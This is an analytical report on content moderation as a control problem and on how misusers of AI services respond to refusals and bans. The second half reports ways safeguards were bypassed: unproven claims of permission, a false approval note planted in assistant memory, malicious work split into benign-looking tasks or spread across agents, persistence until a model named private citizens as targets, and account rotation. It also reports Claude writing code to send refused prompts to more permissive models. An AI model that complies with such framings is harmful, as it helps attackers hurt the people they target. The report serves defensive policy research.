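The model also assumes that everyone knows the limit. If the limit is 5 but a person believes it is 4, the filter will lead them to tone down a post that they could have published unchanged.

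### Moderation as a control problem

Ahmadi and colleagues' platform chooses one filter and keeps it. Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, instead let a simulated moderator adjust its decisions as conditions change. They borrow from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and cruise control. Their framework has five parts:

- The state is what the moderator measures at each step: the total harmfulness of posts, the number of posts, and the engagement that they receive from other users.
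- The reference is the desired state. In the simulation, it was an average harmfulness of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, with as much activity and engagement as there would be without moderation.
- The actions are to leave a post alone, warn its author, demote it so that fewer people see it, remove it, or ban its author.
- The loss adds up the squared gaps between state and reference, each as a proportion of the reference. Harmfulness 20% above its target adds 0.04. A further penalty applies when an action is too harsh or too mild for the post.
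- Replanning means that the moderator works out a series of actions, carries out only the first, observes the new state and plans again.

The simulation had 10,000 users and 100 time steps. Tessa and colleagues took the average effects of each action from earlier studies of real platforms.

| Action | Effect on the post | Average effect on its author afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None | 10% less harmful |
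| Demotion | Counts for 75% less | None |
| Removal | Disappears | 20% less harmful and 20% less active |
| Ban | Disappears | Never posts again |

The table compares the average losses of two controllers with those of simpler strategies, both under ordinary conditions and when outside events cause a temporary surge in harmful posts. The predictive controller estimates each action's effects up to 50 steps ahead, using a shortcut instead of planning the full series of actions. The PID controller decides how strongly to act based on the current loss, the accumulated loss and the latest change in loss, and uses similar forecasts to choose the actions.

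| Strategy | Ordinary conditions | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.621 | 1.565 |
| Remove posts above a fixed limit | 0.677 | 1.298 |
| Remove posts above a limit that adjusts to total harmfulness | 0.625 | 1.310 |
| Match the action to the severity of the post | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Predictive controller | 0.080 | 0.912 |
| PID controller | 0.065 | 0.661 |

Under ordinary conditions, removing posts above a fixed limit was slightly worse than doing nothing. It met the harmfulness target, but activity fell by roughly 58% (a loss of 0.34) because each removal made the user who posted permanently less active, and these effects built up. The adjustable limit did hardly any better, so feedback alone was not enough. The controllers did better because they could choose among several actions and weighed activity and engagement as well as harm. The predictive controller banned many users early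 on when it looked ahead only one step or not at all, but used milder actions when it looked ahead 50 steps.

The comparison favours the controllers because they were built to minimise the same loss that the researchers used to score every strategy. They were also given the average effect of each action, which a real platform would have to estimate. A platform that cared much more about harm than about activity might rank the simpler strategies differently.

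Warnings make the simulated users less harmful on average. Reactions vary at random around the averages, and a warning occasionally makes a user more harmful, but the users do not adapt strategically. They do not study the rules, invent code words, open new accounts or follow friends to another site, and warnings never make them better at hiding what they do.

Suppose true harmfulness is 50% above the target, but a third of it takes a coded form that the software scores as zero. The measured total is then exactly on target, so the controller does not act. Tessa and colleagues describe how their framework could handle delays and effects that the moderator has to learn, but have not tested either extension. Learning the effects would not fix this, because the moderator would learn them from the same faulty measurements.

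### Should platforms publish their rules?

Publishing the rules should prevent some mistakes by harmless speakers, but it also shows evaders what to avoid. The strongest evidence that it prevents mistakes comes from an experiment on r/science, a Reddit forum that then had 13 million subscribers. In *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms* (2019), Matias displayed the forum's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. Displaying the rules made newcomers' comments over 8 percentage points more likely to comply and increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average.

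Explaining individual decisions may help too. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that moderators were less likely to remove a user's later posts if they had explained an earlier removal. The study was observational, and forums that give explanations may differ in other ways. Some users may also have avoided further removals by learning to evade the moderators, though that seems unlikely to explain most of the difference in ordinary forums.

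The case against publishing precise details about moderation is that they help evaders more than honest users. This is convincing when the details concern detection. An honest user gains almost nothing from knowing how many messages an hour will trigger a spam filter, while a spammer can use that number to stay just below it. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes a similar distinction by requiring platforms to give users a reason for restricting a post, unless the post is deceptive commercial content sent in bulk.

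Secrecy about the rules themselves is harder to defend, because evaders can often work them out. Suppose a filter blocks posts above a secret limit on a severity scale from 0 to 100. Someone who can write test posts of known severity starts at 50, moves to 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range. Seven posts are enough to find the limit to within a point. An organised group can do this on throwaway accounts and share the answer, but an honest user who may lose their only account after three violations cannot safely run the same test and has to rely on rumour.

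*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), by Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, gives some theoretical support to the argument for publishing moderation rules. It identifies conditions under which hiding a decision rule leads to more errors than publishing it, because people respond to their mistaken guesses about the rule. Whether a platform meets those conditions depends on how well its users guess the rule.

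Platforms can usually publish their rules, with examples, and explain each removal while keeping their detection signals secret. But rules and detection signals sometimes overlap. A list of banned hashtags is both a rule and a detection method, and Instagram users could find out which tags were blocked by searching for them.

Nobody seems to have measured in one experiment how much publishing detailed rules helps honest users and how much it helps evaders. A platform could publish the rules in a random selection of its forums, then have people read a random sample of posts from forums with and without them. If honest users benefit more, the number of harmless posts that moderators remove should fall by more than the number of disguised violations rises. The readers would need to know the current code words, and the forums would need to share few members so that evaders could not use what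 they learned in one forum in another.

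## How people who misuse AI services respond to refusals and bans

When an AI model refuses a request, the user can reword it, claim to have permission, or split the work into parts that look harmless. If the developer closes the user's account, the user can open another, buy or steal one, switch to a different company, or run an open-weight model on their own computer. The user can also give up. Security researchers and AI companies documented most of these responses in 2026, but nobody has measured how common each one is. Giving up is the hardest to observe because it leaves no further activity to find.

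### Claiming permission

The most direct evidence comes from prompt logs on attackers' own computers, which record what they typed into coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied these logs. The attackers had exposed them online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Cisco Talos concluded that safeguards gave little protection. Attackers often just claimed that they owned the target, or that the work was for a hacking competition or a bug bounty, and the model complied without proof. The logs contained no elaborate jailbreaks. In one case, a model described a bulk-mail campaign as close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up for the service named in the messages. After the operator replied that the recipients were former users of that service, the model no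 longer objected. It also produced an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers.

Some attackers told the assistant only once that they had approval. A fraudster building a chatbot to cheat cryptocurrency owners stored a note in the assistant's long-term memory stating that all targets had prior approval, so every later session began with that assumption. An attacker who does this doesn't have to repeat the claim to get past the safeguards, however many requests follow.

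Many such claims are true, so developers cannot simply make their models reject them. One set of files apparently belonged to a legitimate researcher, who had listed the systems he was authorised to test and recorded more than 40 findings. Refusals can also hurt defenders. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes how a cloud model refused to analyse forensic data for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security breach in July 2026.

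The logs also contain refusals that made a difference. One operator with little knowledge of programming got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic by saying it was for testing his home network. The model began refusing to help with repairs when it emerged that he seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions. Cisco Talos counts this as a failure because the basic tool already existed. That seems a little harsh, since the operator could hardly maintain the tool himself and had to keep arguing with the model.

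These logs come from people careless enough to expose them, and more careful attackers may behave differently. Someone who gave up after one refusal would also have left little for researchers to notice. The logs therefore show that a simple claim of permission can work, but not how often it does.

### Rewording and splitting the work

AI companies see the same behaviour. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an Iranian attacker used free accounts to build tools for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the attacker broke the project into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over several smaller sessions. An evaluation that tested only the openly malicious requests would have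 missed this weakness.

Software can automate the planning needed to split up the work. Cisco Talos describes a hacking toolkit that divided each attack among more than a dozen AI agents and gave them neutrally worded instructions, so that no single agent's task looked like an attack. Once someone has written such a toolkit, disguising each new attack takes little extra effort.

Persistence sometimes worked too. Claude refused a Chinese user's request for a weekly report on people whom the authorities considered a threat to stability. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

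One AI laboratory searched for weaknesses much as a red team would. It tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning for use in distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Anthropic blocked the vast majority, but the laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. Blocking so many requests did little good because the laboratory needed only a few to succeed.

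A refusal can also change what an operation produces without ending it. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The people he had wanted to name were presumably safer, but a count of active operations would not show this effect.

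### Coming back after a ban

In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, but it banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location.

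The platform's operator regained access within days and was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The developer also changed the platform to send more permissive models the prompts that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

Other groups had replacement accounts ready. According to Anthropic, people working for the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning for training Alibaba's own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. One person producing fake political news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. For people this well prepared, a ban causes little delay and no expense beyond the price of another account.

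Some bans come too late because the user no longer needs the account. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local AI models. Banning the consultant interrupted further development but left the system running. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets had already built simulation software that worked offline.

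Anthropic chose these examples because they were notable and says that they are not typical, so they may make bans look less effective than they are. It is also much easier to learn that someone has returned than that someone has stopped. If a company bans 100 people and later recognises 20 of them under new names, the other 80 may have given up, moved to another service or returned without being noticed. The share who continued misusing AI could be anything from 20% to 100%.

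A larger sample does not solve this problem. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

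Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. A change in the mix of users may also explain part of it, as in the earlier filter example, where the crude attackers gave up. If 41 of every 67 low-risk users had left and everyone else had stayed, the share would have risen from 33% to 56% even though nobody had become more dangerous.

The study covers only what people did before they were banned. It also treats each account as a separate actor, so someone who returned under a new name could be counted twice. The 832 accounts were a subset of those banned, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail to classify their techniques, so people who used Claude only briefly or hid their purpose well are less likely to be included.

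### Stolen and resold access

Many attackers use someone else's account. Companies that build products on an AI model connect to it with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at that customer's expense, and the misuse appears to come from a legitimate business.

Anthropic describes an activist hacker who used only stolen API keys in a month-long campaign against European political organisations and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Cancelling a stolen key interrupts an honest customer's service, and an attacker with a supply of keys can switch to another.

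Google Threat Intelligence Group found that underground demand for accounts with Gemini, Claude and several coding tools had risen sharply, and that average prices had more than doubled during the year, according to SecurityBrief US's summary of the September edition of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

A higher price for accounts could mean that more people want to misuse AI, or that bans have made working accounts scarcer. Sales figures would help separate the two explanations, since rising demand should increase the number of accounts sold and a shortage should reduce it. Some buyers may not be trying to avoid safeguards, because the high price of legitimate access also drives the trade.

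How long an account lasts matters as much as its price. If an account costs $20 and works for ten days, access costs $2 a day. If the price doubles to $40 and bans cut the account's life to five days, access costs $8 a day. That increase would hardly deter a gang demanding a large ransom, but it might discourage someone who is only experimenting.

Buyers also risk being cheated. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap "Claude" access, secretly connected customers to a different model, and stole the login details of their real Claude accounts. Such fraud makes the market less attractive to people trying to get around a ban, but it also harms people who just wanted a discount.

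### Moving to another model

Cisco Talos found one clear example of an attacker moving to an uncensored model, meaning one without the usual refusals. The attacker, who spoke Spanish, was looking for weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram, apparently to steal cryptocurrency. Refusals delayed the attacker, who spent a lot of time trying to persuade one model before switching to an uncensored one that did the work quickly. In at least one case, the attacker's AI agent then copied an application's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

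The security company ReliaQuest considers it common for criminals to switch from the leading AI models to uncensored open ones such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* ("Hackers are boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse"), summarises its June findings. Criminals switched because the leading models' safeguards interrupted attacks partway through and jailbreaks did not work reliably. The open models gave worse results but were more predictable, and no provider could cut off a model running on the attacker's own machine.

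This seems to contradict the finding that simple claims of permission usually worked. Part of the explanation may be that the recovered logs were mostly from tools that connect to the leading companies' models, so people who had already abandoned those models would rarely appear in them. The kind of request probably matters too, since a model may help someone look for a flaw in a website he claims to own but refuse to continue once the work is plainly an attack. Antipov gives no figures for how many criminals have switched, so ReliaQuest's finding is hard to weigh against the logs.

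The British government's National Cyber Security Centre saw signs of the same shift in November. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. This fits the idea that misuse moves to wherever safeguards are weakest, but the centre did not establish that other services had first refused these attackers. Some may have chosen open models because they were cheap, and would have done so even without refusals.

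The best evidence that safeguards drove users to another model concerns Zhipu, a Chinese AI company. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to collect answers to hacking problems from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

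A researcher planning bird flu experiments that could have produced a virus better adapted to mammals also ended up using older models. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5 over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model could have given, though nobody ran the same project with a stronger model for comparison. Still, the case shows how a safeguard might reduce harm even when the user carries on.

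Apart from Zhipu's attempt, none of the misuse cases in Anthropic's report involved Fable or the company's even more capable Mythos models. Strong safeguards may be the reason, but Fable was on sale for only part of the period, and the general public could not use Mythos.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Refusals and bans do little to control an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so its developer can try to make it less capable of causing harm before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

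The model's score therefore fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the share of test problems it failed. But the previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five sixths of the improvement. Someone who had moved to the older model after a refusal elsewhere would find the new one far more capable, even with the dangerous material removed.

The reduction may be modest because hacking relies heavily on general programming and reasoning. Anthropic's research on distillation supports this explanation. Anthropic found that a model trained on a leading model's answers can acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when those answers contain little about either subject. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, and it accuses Moonshot of practising it, but the finding is plausible. Removing material may work better for subjects that depend on specialised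 facts than for those that depend on general skill.

The test score also doesn't show how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot removed. An attacker could train the downloaded model on the missing material, which would take data, computing power and some expertise. Measuring that effort would be a better guide to the value of the removal than the 9.5 percentage point fall in the score.

### Do safeguards only move misuse?

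The argument that people who are refused or banned simply switch to another account or service is strongest for organised and skilled attackers. They keep spare accounts, steal API keys and build software that sends each request to whichever model will accept it, so a refusal hinders them little. Open models also keep improving, and developers can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. If this argument is right, stricter safeguards at one company mainly improve that company's own misuse figures and inconvenience its honest users.

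Attackers who carry on after a refusal or ban may still do less damage, because the alternatives they found were often weaker, slower or less reliable. The attacker's skill also matters. Cisco Talos found that novices could make programs that technically worked but struggled to improve them, while experts built highly effective ones. Novices depend more on a model's help, so losing access to the best models should set them back more than experts.

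Both sides can accept the same facts, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 people try to use a leading model for an attack, and 30 would succeed if the model had no safeguards. With safeguards, 20 people give up, 20 talk their way past the refusals and still succeed 30% of the time, and 60 switch to an open model.

| Success rate with the open model | Successful attacks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
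| 10% | 12 | 60% |
| 20% | 18 | 40% |
| 30% | 24 | 20% |

In every row, 80 of the 100 people carry on, and most of them move elsewhere. Yet the safeguards prevent more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded if the open model is poor, and only a fifth if it is as good as the leading model. Case reports are not enough to determine how many attacks safeguards prevent, because they mostly describe people who carried on and don't show how well those people would have done without the obstacle.

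Safeguards on the leading models therefore probably prevent more harm while the gap between those models and the best open model is wide. Kimi's rise from 33% to 81% in the hacking test suggests that the gap can narrow quickly in at least some subjects. When it does, the same safeguards may only shift harm to open models instead of reducing it.

A refusal or ban that only delays an attacker is still useful if defenders use the time. In a week, the target may repair the flaw he meant to exploit. A week's delay matters much less if he is building a tool he can use for years, as the consultant in Mali was.

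### Data that could settle the question

AI companies could begin by publishing what happens after a random sample of refusals. Reviewers would exclude harmless requests and record whether each remaining user stopped, reworded the request, claimed permission or split up the task, and whether they succeeded. If 10% of 1,000 such users chose a particular response, the margin of error for that figure would be about two percentage points. The sample would be more informative than a collection of striking cases because it would include people who gave up at once.

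Companies would have to compare records to find out where the others went. They occasionally do this already, as when Anthropic discovered a propaganda operation in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about users who had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier misuse. A systematic comparison would match payment details, network addresses and other traces across companies, and report how many banned users reappeared within a week, a month and three months. An independent body could do the matching with scrambled identifiers and publish only totals, since some of the people involved would be innocent.

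Matching alone would still not provide a comparison group, but the score a company uses to decide bans might. If the company bans everyone who scores 80 or more, users at 79 and 80 should be much alike except for the ban. If the banned users' total misuse across companies equals that of the users who kept their accounts, the ban only moved the misuse elsewhere. A lower total would mean that the ban prevented some misuse, at least among users near the threshold, who may respond differently from the most dangerous ones.

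Open-weight models are the largest gap in the evidence, because no company sees what people do with them. The firms and police forces that investigate break-ins could record which models the attackers used and whether any surviving logs show an earlier refusal. They could also record how far each attack got, since a move to a weaker model matters less if more of those attacks fail. Investigators would need to report every case they checked for such traces, including those where they found none, or the data would again cover only careless attackers.
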